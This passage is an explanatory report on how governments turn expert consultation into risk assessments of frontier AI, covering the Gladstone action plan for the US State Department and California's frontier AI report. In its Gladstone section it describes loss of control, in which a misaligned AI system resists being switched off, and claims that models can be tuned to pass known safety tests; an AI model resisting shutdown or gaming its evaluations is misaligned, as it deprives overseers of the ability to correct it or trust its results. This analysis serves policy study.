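# How Governments Turn Expert Consultation into Risk Assessments of Advanced AI

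## What is a consultative risk assessment, and why do governments use it for AI?

A consultative risk assessment is a judgement about danger that a government reaches largely by asking people. Officials, or a group they appoint or hire, question engineers, company staff, academics, affected businesses and sometimes the general public. They consider the answers alongside past cases and technical research, then write down what harm could occur, how likely it is, how severe it would be and how sure they are. Many of these documents end with advice. The approach is older than AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 specialists, notes that analysts have relied on expert judgement in fields from nuclear safety to terrorism studies.

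Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and the ones people expect to follow them. Their range of uses makes them hard to assess. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, can write software, answer chemistry questions and operate other programs. Nobody can list all the ways it might go wrong, as an assessor could for a program that only reads breast scans. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that standards bodies wrote most existing AI risk standards for narrower systems, before models of this kind appeared.

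### The water plant question

Officials want to know, for example, whether an AI model could help an amateur attack a water treatment plant, and the kind of answer they get depends on the method they use.

The loosest method is consultation, which means asking people outside the drafting team for information, opinion or comment through interviews, meetings or written submissions. Officials would talk to plant operators, security firms and model developers, and perhaps to other stakeholders, meaning anyone with knowledge of the decision or an interest in it. They would learn things that they could not learn from laboratory tests. For example, the New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH’s water suppliers* (2026) reports that remote and automated operation lets the treatment plant in Concord run with less than half the staff it would need offline, according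 to its superintendent. He or she also knows that the same connections give hackers more ways in. Consultation does not produce a probability, though, and the people who answer may not be typical.

Expert elicitation is stricter. An analyst picks specialists, asks each of them the same precisely worded question under a fixed procedure, and records their judgements, usually as numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) contains a template for cyber risks. The analyst names a test task and tells the experts to suppose that a model succeeds at it more than nine times out of ten but mostly fails at anything harder. The analyst then asks how likely a particular attacker with full access to that model would be to complete a particular step. In the plant example, the question might be how likely an untrained person would be to reach the control system. Each expert gives a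 best guess and an interval around it. The procedure is a modified Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a recent Delphi study with 272 experts.

Evidence synthesis means reviewing existing research and records and stating what they jointly support, without taking new measurements. By late 2026, those records included attacks on water systems. In January, an unknown intruder broke into the office network of a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico, with heavy help from two commercial AI models. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial security firm Dragos, reported that the intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial control systems. One of the models independently identified a possible route to those systems, but the attempt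 to get through failed. In July, water systems in at least 12 US states were attacked, and the US government tentatively attributed the attacks to Iran. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reported altered water pressure in some towns and precautionary advice to boil water, but only limited disruption overall.

The official warnings followed. In August, as Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reported, US agencies announced that attackers were aiming AI-generated scripts at a make of controller that the energy, water and farming industries use. An FBI advisory in November, the subject of IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*, described a tool that lets people with limited technical expertise automate several stages of an intrusion. Later that month the US cybersecurity agency CISA judged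 that such tools add speed and scale and leave the attackers' techniques unchanged, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. A careful reviewer would conclude that AI now cuts the time and expertise an attack takes, and that none of these records shows an amateur disrupting a plant. (The Monterrey intruder, who had also got into several Mexican government bodies, may have been an amateur only in waterworks.)

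A risk assessment has to go further and reach a reasoned judgement of what could happen, how likely and how severe it is, and how sure the assessors are. For the water plant, they would combine an estimate of likelihood with an estimate of damage, which could range from a boil-water notice to a poisoned supply. They would also assess the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond what the same amateur could do with a search engine and the equipment manuals.

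Recommending what to do about a risk raises questions of cost, legal authority and who should carry the burden, which incident records cannot settle. Taking Concord's plant offline, for example, would more than double the staff it needs. During the Biden administration, the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to make water utilities adopt basic security measures, but Sabin recounts that it withdrew the policy after legal challenges from states and industry groups.

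### Why officials depend on judgement

An actuary who models floods can check the model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues note that this check is missing for catastrophic AI harms because the events have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. Nuclear engineers had no long record of meltdowns either, so in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 they broke a hypothetical accident down into small failures, gave each a probability and combined the results. This technique works when designers can name the parts of a system and the ways each part fails, but they cannot do that for a general-purpose model.

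Lesser incidents do exist, but they are hard to count. Many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that the entries may be the events that drew the most attention rather than the most probable or most severe ones. Public catalogues of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI was involved. As attackers of every kind adopt AI, there are also fewer attacks without it to use as a baseline. Jackson and colleagues expect that measuring what AI adds may eventually require experiments with recruited participants.

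Governments also rely on AI companies for much of their information about the models. The private sector produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established that year. Companies also design most of the methods for testing whether their own models are safe. The law requires some disclosures, but the panel writes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. An official with a question about water plants must therefore ask the firm that sells the model, or find outsiders who can test it or make an informed guess.

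The workshop participants thought that meaningful estimates need people who understand both AI and the field where the harm would occur, and that such people are rare. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) illustrates the shortage. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of its attack scenarios, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, and language models were used in place of the expert panel for the rest.

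Careful expert elicitation is slow and expensive, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that rapidly evolving fields cannot wait for it. One study cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow three- to eightfold during a twelve-month study, so the first interviews would be about much weaker systems than those on sale when the study was published.

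However, expert judgement cannot replace data. Experts struggle to give informed answers when they have nothing to calibrate against, and Jackson and colleagues see the growing use of elicitation as partly a way to compensate for weak tests. Relying on it too heavily shifts the uncertainty into the experts' judgements without reducing it.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls an "evidence dilemma". They can make consequential decisions now on insufficient science, or wait for better evidence, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late" to intervene. Modellers face a version of the same problem. Their models of catastrophe are meant to help prevent catastrophes, but nobody can show that such a model is accurate until there have been catastrophes to test it against.

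The dilemma does not by itself favour early action, because a premature rule can address the wrong danger, cost a great deal and prove hard to repeal. How serious the dilemma is also depends on the harm. In cybersecurity, small failures tend to come before large ones. In 2026 alone, officials could learn from a failed intrusion, a wave of minor disruptions and several federal warnings. Biological weapons are a harder case. The panel reports that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy an engineered agent, but finds the actual extent of the risk poorly understood. Waiting for a first attack is not a reasonable way to resolve that uncertainty. The panel calls the dilemma serious but not insurmountable, and points to more realistic tests, research on what goes on inside models, and monitoring after release.

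### From scope to government response

The general risk management standards that Ziosi and colleagues survey share the same basic steps: plan, identify the risks, analyse them, evaluate them against a criterion for acceptable risk, and reduce them, with consultation throughout. A government study carries out these steps within a public procedure.

The organisers of a consultative risk assessment first decide which systems and harms to cover, and over what period. The most likely error at this stage is an omission that readers later take for reassurance. For example, the General Assembly confined the UN panel to non-military matters, so the absence of autonomous weapons from its report doesn't indicate how dangerous they are. Next, the organisers choose whom to consult. They can go wrong by choosing whoever is easiest to reach, since those people may know about waterworks but little about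 AI, or the reverse. When gathering evidence, the usual mistake is to treat what people report as a fair sample of what happens, even though utilities have reasons to keep quiet about break-ins and developers have reasons to share their better test results.

Assessors then weigh the evidence, and they make a mistake if they treat a capability as a risk. A high score on a hacking test is evidence of what a model can do, but the risk to a plant also depends on who wants to attack it, what they can reach and how well the operator defends it.

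The danger in drafting is false precision, where a single figure goes into the summary and the doubts about it stay in an annex. Suppose an attack has three steps and experts give an amateur a 30% chance of success at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. But an AI model that is good enough to help with one step may well be good enough to help with the others. In the extreme case, where success at one step guarantees success at all three, the chance is 30%. The experts' estimates are consistent with both figures. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence, and that this assumption is rarely justified.

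Reviewers then read the draft, and the risk at this stage is that they depend on the parties under review. Ziosi and colleagues report that in early audits of AI systems, the developer often chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, set the scope, and in some cases could veto publication of bad results. A public process can also suffer capture, in which the parties it should assess or regulate steer it towards their own interests.

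When the writers make recommendations, they may rely too heavily on an estimate. A model that covers only some of the ways an attack could happen gives something like a lower bound on the risk. That may be good enough for deciding which defence to fund first, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe. In the final stage, government officials accept, reject or ignore the advice. The most likely error here is to treat the assessment as finished while the technology keeps changing.

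### Five institutional forms

Governments organize this sequence in several ways. The Gladstone report is a commissioned study that a private company wrote for the US State Department after about 200 conversations. California appointed a working group. The UN body is an international scientific panel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also comes from what is in effect an international scientific panel, which has its own expert advisory panel. Agencies also invite comments from the public or do the work themselves. The table shows the typical pattern for each arrangement.

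| Form | Who writes | Who is asked | Does it recommend policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned study | An outside contractor | People the contractor selects, often in private interviews | Usually, if the client wants it |
| Appointed working group | Members whom officials name | Invited experts and stakeholders, sometimes the public | Usually, at least as principles |
| International scientific panel | Experts serving in a personal capacity | Outside experts, informally; published research is the main source | No |
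| Open call for comment | Respondents write the submissions; agency staff write the questions and any summary | Anyone who chooses to reply | Respondents do; the call does not |
| Agency's own assessment | Government staff | Other agencies, developers, outside testers | Sometimes, often as practical advice |

Scientific panels deliberately avoid recommending policy. In its *FAQ*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI rules out setting rules, enforcing standards or prescribing policy. Its members hope that a purely scientific mandate will let their findings hold across regions and outlast changes of government. A contractor with a single client doesn't need this restraint. Agencies often fall between the two. CISA's November alert, for example, told organisations to reduce their exposure to the internet and rehearse their response to an attack, but it didn't propose changes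 to the law.

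## How did 200 conversations become an action plan for the US State Department?

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation invited bids for a report on the risks of advanced AI. The bureau deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and it wanted help deciding whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs government employees on AI, won the $250,000 contract.

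The company had done much to create the demand for the study. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, and his brother Edouard, its chief technology officer, had been briefing US officials since 2021. Many officials agreed that the risks were significant but said another department was responsible for dealing with them. Late in 2021 the brothers found the bureau, which put out the tender after more briefings.

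The bureau was hiring assessors who already had a view. This was not improper, since an office often learns of a new problem from the people who go on to study it. The Harris brothers told VentureBeat that the language model GPT-3 had made them seriously worried in 2020, that they left their previous AI company to look into the risks, and that those risks led them to found Gladstone with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. Edouard Harris later wrote that the team had started with "concerns, but no preconceptions" and had looked for reasons to change its mind, though an outsider has no good way to check that.

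The work took thirteen months and produced two main documents. The first was *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), a technical background study from November 2023. The second was the action plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), which runs to 247 pages according to TIME. It went to the State Department on 26 February 2024 and to the public two weeks later. Both documents open with a disclaimer that their views are not those of the department. The government paid for the assessment but did not endorse it, though the phrase "government-commissioned report" can suggest otherwise.

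### Two risks and five lines of effort

Harris and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. The first, which they call weaponization, is that people could use AI to design or carry out catastrophic biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or to direct swarms of robots. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Harris and colleagues trace this danger mainly to alignment failure, in which the system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a very capable system might resist being switched off whatever its goal is.

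They expect competition to make both dangers worse. The leading companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the action plan defines as AI that outperforms humans in every economically and strategically relevant domain. If the first company to build AGI takes most of the profit, each company has a reason to put speed ahead of safety.

The plan has five parts, called lines of effort. They run roughly in order, so that early restrictions leave time for the slower work of building laws and institutions.

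| Line of effort | Aim | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stabilise development over the next one to three years | An observatory to track advanced AI, interim safeguards for developers, a task force to oversee them, controls on the supply chain |
| 2 | Prepare the government for incidents | Working groups across agencies, training for officials, a list of warning signs, contingency plans |
| 3 | Build technical capacity | Public money for safety research, safety and security standards |
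| 4 | Put the safeguards into law, for the period from about the fourth year | A licensing agency called the Frontier AI Systems Administration, civil and criminal liability |
| 5 | Extend the safeguards abroad | New international law, an agency to verify compliance, joint supply chain controls with allies |

The title refers to the engineering principle that several overlapping safeguards should protect against the failure of any one of them. The plan admits that some of its recommendations may be flawed and asks specialists to vet them. It also calls itself the most complete framework anyone had proposed.

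### The breakout timeline

Harris and colleagues propose that regulators measure their margin of safety with the AI breakout timeline, the time an actor would need to train a system from scratch that equals the current state of the art, under stated assumptions. Nuclear analysts similarly use "breakout time" for the time a state would need to make the material for a bomb. Harris and colleagues give the example of rules that would keep the breakout timeline for a model equivalent to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, at 18 months under worst-case assumptions.

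The time needed to train a model is the number of operations training takes, known as training compute, divided by the number the available chips can perform each second. One outside estimate puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Eighteen months is about 47 million seconds, so training the model in that time takes roughly 4.4 × 10^17 operations a second. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of the period, has a rated speed of about 10^15 operations a second. If 40% of that speed is usable in practice, the training would take about 1,100 chips. An authority that wanted 18 months' warning would therefore have to make sure that nobody it distrusted could assemble more than that.

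These chip numbers are an illustration, not the authors' own. The measure depends on the training method. If a better method cuts the necessary calculations by a factor of ten, the same 1,100 chips finish in under two months. A worst-case assumption has to allow for methods that nobody has published yet, and the choice of assumption largely determines the answer.

The 18-month target also doesn't follow from the arithmetic. Regulators would set the period according to how much warning contingency planners need. The breakout timeline is best understood as a way to make that policy choice explicit, not as a measure of how dangerous a GPT-4 equivalent would be in the wrong hands.

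### Where the compute ceiling came from

The most drastic proposal was for Congress to outlaw training AI models with more than a certain amount of computing power. A new federal agency would set the limit. Developers below the limit but above a lower threshold would need the government's permission to train and deploy new models. The public executive summary mentions this licensing requirement but not the limit, which is in the full report.

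The argument for the action plan starts from the claim that models improve predictably as developers increase their size, data and computing power. This is the best-supported step in the argument, and it doesn't depend on interviews. Harris and colleagues set out the published evidence for it in the 2023 survey. The compute behind leading models was growing more than fourfold a year.

The next step in the argument is that more capable models would be dangerous. On weaponization, the survey forecasts that AI systems would very likely show at least some of a list of worrying capabilities within three years, including executing catastrophic malware attacks, assisting in the design of bioweapons and directing swarms of autonomous agents. Researchers at the labs had raised these possibilities publicly and privately, so the forecast mixes testimony with technical extrapolation. The three years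 ended in November 2026. By then the UN's scientific panel had found that AI was lowering the expertise needed to develop an engineered biological agent, which is enough to satisfy the loosest item on the list. The forecast was about capabilities, so the absence of a catastrophic attack does not count against it.

The report acknowledges that the case for loss of control is weaker. In *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, Krietzberg, who read the full report for the news site TheStreet, quotes its statement that there is "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously. The report adds that there is none that it would behave safely either. It relies on theoretical arguments and on experiments with weaker systems, an approach that it says has significant limitations. The survey describes the level of capability at which systems might become hard to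 control as "currently unknown". This matters a great deal for setting a ceiling, because there is no evidence from which to put a number on that level.

Another premise is that companies will not hold back on their own, and the interviews contribute more to this one. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that one person at an unnamed lab described what the authors called a "lax approach to safety", which came from a wish not to slow down. The economic argument would stand without this interview, since competing firms have an obvious reason to hurry, but the interview shows that someone inside a lab thought this was actually happening.

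The action plan recommends limiting computing power rather than relying on a regulator to test each finished model and ban the dangerous ones. It argues that a test can reveal a dangerous capability but can't prove that one is absent, and that a developer who knows the questions in advance can adjust a model to pass. That reasoning holds regardless of its source, but the plan's only evidence that a lab was actually gaming its tests is the word of one anonymous expert with "direct knowledge" of the lab's practices.

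Computing power, by contrast, is visible to a government. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the authors regard this hardware as the main bottleneck in AI progress. They acknowledge, however, that as algorithms improve, the same capability needs less compute, so limits on compute could eventually become impractical. The survey suggests that better algorithms might take AI past median human performance on virtually all tasks even if scaling stopped. The authors therefore suggest that the agency could explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, though they accept that this might harm the US industry and prove unworkable.

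Everything up to this point could equally support mandatory reporting, or licensing without a ban. The authors chose a legal ceiling on their own judgement, expecting it to moderate the race between developers and slow the improvement of chips. Some of the people they consulted may have favoured a ban, but the public accounts of the project do not show how many supported or opposed it. In the executive summary, the authors write only that "after consulting with stakeholders and experts", they believe the measures are proportionate.

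The level of the ceiling was a judgement too, and it caused the most confusion. In *On the Gladstone Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) found a four-tier chart in the full text, with tier 2 starting at 10^23 operations, tier 3 at 10^24 and tier 4 at 10^25. The authors considered tier 4 too risky to develop for the time being. On the estimate above, GPT-4 used about twice the tier 4 minimum, so the ceiling would have outlawed training a model that was already on sale. TIME instead describes the example ceiling as just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Mowshowitz thought the lowest realistic level for an outright ban was 10^27, a hundred times the tier 4 minimum.

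Edouard Harris replied under the review that all the numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations". He said they showed how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds, and that the field was moving too fast for any fixed figure to last. Mowshowitz accepted the correction, but answered that the warning needed to appear wherever a reader might see the numbers alone, and that people would probably treat them as a proposal anyway. He was right on the second point, because a number in a policy document is easier to quote than the principle behind it.

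Raising the ceiling would also be difficult. The agency could lift it once developers had sufficiently proved that the most advanced models were safe, but the authors had argued that tests cannot prove the absence of dangerous capabilities. The proof would have to come from elsewhere, presumably the safety research in the third line of effort. If that research did not succeed, the temporary ceiling could last indefinitely.

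### What anonymous witnesses can establish

Jeremie Harris explained in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* how the team chose its interviewees. The team already knew the field's main contributors, many of them personally, and tried to reach every important group with an informed opinion, including people sceptical of AI risk. At the labs it spoke to executives and to policy, safety and capabilities staff. It also visited universities in the US and Britain and met AI auditors and civil society groups. In workshops, government officials and specialists in weapons of mass destruction looked for faults in the analysis and recommendations.

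This is a sensible way to find knowledgeable people, and the workshops put the draft through some hostile review before its release. But the people consulted are not a sample from which anyone can calculate proportions. The executive summary lists the kinds of people consulted, but not their names, the questions they answered or how many gave each answer. Neither Mowshowitz nor Krietzberg, who both worked from the full report, describes an interview protocol or a count of responses. Mowshowitz asked what percentage of those questioned thought their own lab was unprepared.

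*Big Picture AI Safety*, an interview study from nearly the same period, March 2023 to February 2024, shows that doing better takes little effort. The interviewer explains that participants were to answer from their own understanding and avoid deferring to others. The summary separates what "many respondents" expected from what a "smaller handful" expected, which is imprecise but lets a reader tell a common view from a rare one.

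Mowshowitz counted three anonymous stories in the section on whether labs could keep control of their systems, and noted that a sceptic could fairly assume they came from the three most worried people out of 200. Three is 1.5% of 200, but many of the 200 worked in government, universities or cloud companies and could not have known what happened inside a lab. As a share of lab employees, three would be 30% if the group included ten of them and 3% if it included a hundred. Others may have shared the concern without having a story in the report. The three stories therefore show that some insiders were worried, but not whether they were typical.

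How much one witness can prove depends on the claim. According to one account in the report, a lab tested newly enhanced autonomous agents with no monitoring or controls. One honest witness who saw this happen is enough to establish it, and an investigator who knew the lab's name could check its records. Another person thought their lab's containment measures could not hold an AGI. That is an expert opinion about a system that did not exist, and a reader would need to know the person's reasons and what colleagues thought in order to weigh it. Edouard Harris also passed on a "running joke" at one lab that its security was so poor that the lab did more for America's adversaries than they did for themselves. The joke is some evidence about morale, but a security auditor would learn very little from it.

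Other claims need numbers. According to the action plan, security at many labs could not withstand a sustained theft campaign by a sophisticated attacker, in the private judgement of "many of their own technical staff". "Many" staff might mean six people or sixty. An official deciding whether to regulate one careless firm or the whole industry would want to know how many staff held this view and how many labs they came from.

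Still, there was good reason for the secrecy, as Jeremie Harris told Perrigo that many of these employees expected to lose their influence over key decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. Their employers had reasons to present a calmer picture, and a study that relied on official company statements would have inherited that bias. Anonymous interviews let an assessor hear things that nobody will say on the record, but readers cannot judge the witness's position, motives or access, and have to trust the assessor's selection. The people most eager to talk may also be the most alarmed.

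Anonymous testimony is therefore most useful as a lead. If the State Department had wanted to act on the story about unmonitored agents, it could have asked in confidence which lab was involved, requested the test records and put the allegation to the company. Nobody else could do this from the published report, because it named neither the individuals nor their employers.

By 2026 some lab staff were saying such things under their own names. Fortune (2026) reported in September that researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and that two current employees had confirmed parts of it. One of them was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science. This makes it easier to believe that the anonymous witnesses of 2023 were real and sincere, but it cannot confirm what any of them said about a particular lab's security or tests.

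### The poll about 2024

In December 2023 the team asked a few researchers at the frontier of AI for the chance that "we end up on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome" during 2024. That wording comes from a thread by Edouard Harris that Mowshowitz reproduces. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Harris later said that the team had asked only "5-10" people. He called the 20% slightly anomalous, but added that those working on the most advanced systems gave higher numbers in every case.

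No observation at the end of 2024 could have shown whether these figures were right. The question was whether humanity would end up on a path to catastrophe during 2024, which could happen years before the catastrophe itself. If a disaster strikes in 2031, a respondent could say that the decisive mistake came in 2024, and if nothing has happened by then, the same respondent could say that the path was longer than expected or that somebody changed course in time.

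The outcome respondents were asked about was also vague. According to Krietzberg, the report described it as "global and irreversible effects". Mowshowitz pointed out that an election result might qualify, and asked whether an AI effort that swung the White House would count. He contrasted this with a definition used by Anthropic, which he recalled as more than 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. Two respondents could picture the same future and give different estimates because one had a lower threshold for catastrophe.

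Even if the question had been about an unmistakable disaster within the year, the result would have revealed little about who was right. Someone who said 4% gave a 96% chance of no disaster, and someone who said 20% gave an 80% chance, so a year without one would favour the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1. The team asked one question, but an analyst needs many such questions to tell good forecasters from bad ones.

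The small sample is a separate problem. With between five and ten answers, the range depends on the two people who gave the lowest and highest, and a pattern among those at the most advanced labs may rest on three or four people. By comparison, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, though size alone does not make forecasts accurate. The Gladstone poll still has some value, because it shows that at the end of 2023 a handful of well-placed people were willing to put the risk well above zero.

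### The objections and the replies

Mowshowitz mostly agreed with the authors about the danger, praised them for a concrete and detailed proposal, and thought a government-backed report could help newcomers take the subject seriously. But he thought the report failed to convince an informed sceptic. Anyone who had followed the debate had already heard the theoretical arguments. In places the authors set the opinions of worried researchers against those of unworried ones, which would not persuade anyone who trusted the unworried ones. The interviews were new, but without statistics a sceptic could attribute their findings to selection.

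This objection is hard to answer, and Edouard Harris did not try to answer it in his reply. He thanked Mowshowitz for an accurate summary and corrected him only about the thresholds. The team may have had a better case than it published. A table of answers by type of employer could have shown whether the witnesses were outliers while still protecting them.

Mowshowitz also found no response to what he considered the best argument against regulation, that governments regulate badly and large companies learn to turn the rules to their advantage. The authors did address the loss of American competitiveness. They argued that the rules would affect few developers, that some loss is unavoidable if companies are to stop passing catastrophic risks on to everyone else, and that better security would keep rivals from stealing American models. Mowshowitz found this reasonable in principle, but he expected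 the thresholds in the example to severely harm competitiveness and drive AI development overseas, mostly to friendly countries such as Britain.

Other critics rejected the premise. Krietzberg complained that the whole report depended on AGI, which did not exist, and that it mentioned evidence for loss of control without exploring it. He interviewed David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, who saw "a lot of hype" but also real threats. Bader doubted that AGI was near, yet liked the five lines of effort and the proposal to secure the supply chain. A recommendation can be sound even when the forecast behind it is doubtful, and better security at AI companies would be worth having whether or not AGI arrives on schedule.

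Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the US government was extremely unlikely to adopt the ceiling. Its policy at the time was to set compute thresholds above which developers faced extra transparency and regulatory requirements, and Allen expected no change without some outside shock. The Harris brothers acknowledged that many in the industry would find their recommendations overzealous, especially the one against publishing the inner workings of powerful models. Jeremie Harris argued that a catastrophe might shut down AI research for everybody, so the industry had its own interest in preventing one. His argument supports the policy but doesn't address Allen's doubt that the government would adopt it.

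The report also raised questions about its writers' interests. Beall left Gladstone and, on the day the report came out, launched Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates). It aimed to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024. It did not disclose its funding commitments, but said it hoped to raise millions of dollars. Beall had helped write an assessment for the government and immediately began lobbying the public for action on the same subject. That does not make the report's claims false, and a person who believes them might well feel obliged to campaign. Gladstone also had a commercial interest, because it sold AI briefings to officials and the plan recommended that the government invest heavily in educating officials about AI.

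There was also pressure to make the report sound less alarming. In a 2025 comment, Edouard Harris recalled strong resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction", and even "AGI", though he did not say who resisted. The published wording was evidently a compromise, and a reader who takes it as a plain record of what the authors believed or what the interviewees told them may underestimate how alarmed they were.

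### What became of the plan

As Allen predicted, Congress had neither set a legal ceiling on training compute nor created the Frontier AI Systems Administration by December 2026. The study was meant to inform a decision about whether the State Department bureau should add AI to the risks it monitors. The department did not answer TIME's question about whether the bureau had done so.

Federal policy came closest to the plan on chips. According to CNAS (2025), a security think tank, the Biden administration proposed worldwide rules on access to advanced AI computing in January 2025. Mowshowitz had observed in March 2024 that almost everyone already agreed on chip export controls in principle and that the government was attempting them, so Gladstone should not be credited with the proposal. The Trump administration then rescinded the rules and began to promote American AI exports. The federal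 government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for removing regulations and encouraging open-source AI, nearly the opposite of what Gladstone had advised.

The Harris brothers went on to write *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which warns that Chinese-made components leave American data centres open to espionage and sabotage. Edouard Harris thought officials had become far more receptive by then. He wrote that in 2023 one would have been lucky to find a single believer among the many sceptics, whereas in 2025 entire offices took AGI seriously. He gave the largest share of the credit for that change to *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that a former OpenAI researcher published online in 2024 without a government commission.

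## What can historical cases add, and how did California use them?

Assessors can use interviews to learn what informed people believe now. They can also study the history of older technologies to learn what companies and officials did when a product looked dangerous but the proof was incomplete, and how things turned out.

Assessors mostly use history to find mechanisms. They look at who held the evidence of harm, what those people gained by keeping quiet, and which early decisions later became too expensive to reverse. One well-documented case is enough to show that a mechanism exists. But to estimate how often something happens, such as how often industries warn regulators about hazards they discovered themselves, an assessor needs a full list of comparable industries, including those where nothing went wrong. Nobody has such a list for technologies like AI. History is also useful for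 testing proposed rules. A legislature that wants AI companies to report accidents can check how airlines and vaccine makers behaved under similar duties, and how much they left out.

California's 2025 report on frontier AI relies more on history than the other assessments covered here do. It uses historical cases to identify mechanisms and test rules, and does not try to estimate frequencies.

### From a veto to a working group

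In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to write safety protocols for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to keep the ability to shut those models down. It would also have let the attorney general sue developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later quoted the veto message, in which Newsom rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

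He then asked three people for that analysis: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. According to the Office of Senator Wiener, they were to help California develop "workable guardrails". Li had argued against SB 1047 in Fortune the month before the veto.

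The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025). Its 23 authors all come from the three leaders' institutions, and none represents a company. The 24 reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many forecasts of catastrophe.

The report relies mainly on the first edition of Bengio's report and on the companies' own test results for its account of the risks. Newsom had vetoed a bill for lack of an analysis of AI's trajectory. On that question, the report says that experts disagree about whether capabilities will advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that there is partial evidence for each view. Newsom's experts added historical cases and eight policy principles. They took no position on any particular bill and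 left out jobs and the environmental effects of data centres.

| Principle, in short | Main historical material |
|---|---|
| 1. Balance benefits against material risks | Pesticide rules, building codes, seat belts |
| 2. Count models, simulations and past cases as evidence, alongside observed harm | Oil companies' climate research |
| 3. Get early design choices right | The early internet |
| 4. Use industry's expertise and verify its claims | Tobacco, energy |
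| 5. Require more transparency | Tobacco |
| 6. Protect whistleblowers, support outside evaluators and share information publicly | Tobacco, energy, existing whistleblower law |
| 7. Collect reports of adverse events | Aviation, vaccines, cybersecurity |
| 8. Fit thresholds to the purpose of the rule | Banking, workplace safety, air pollution |

The executive summary links principles 3 and 4 to their cases. The other pairings are based on the order of the argument in the body.

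### The internet, cigarettes and oil

The internet case concerns design decisions that are hard to undo. The internet's designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. Researchers were already worried about computer security, and a 1976 article counted 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself uncontrollably and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Morris became the first person convicted under the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the network's weaknesses remained, and by the time the internet went commercial they were very expensive to remove. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the chance to build in safety does not last indefinitely. They also note that when legislators do nothing,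 courts make the rules case by case.

The facts fit this lesson only loosely. The 1976 article blamed disorganised operating systems, and Morris's worm got in through weak passwords and bugs in common programs. These are faults of individual machines more than of the network's basic design. The report also attributes present-day cybercrime losses of 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP a year to the missed opportunity, although much cybercrime is ordinary fraud that better protocols would not have stopped. The report acknowledges that the same early decisions made the internet's benefits possible, and a stricter design might have prevented some of them.

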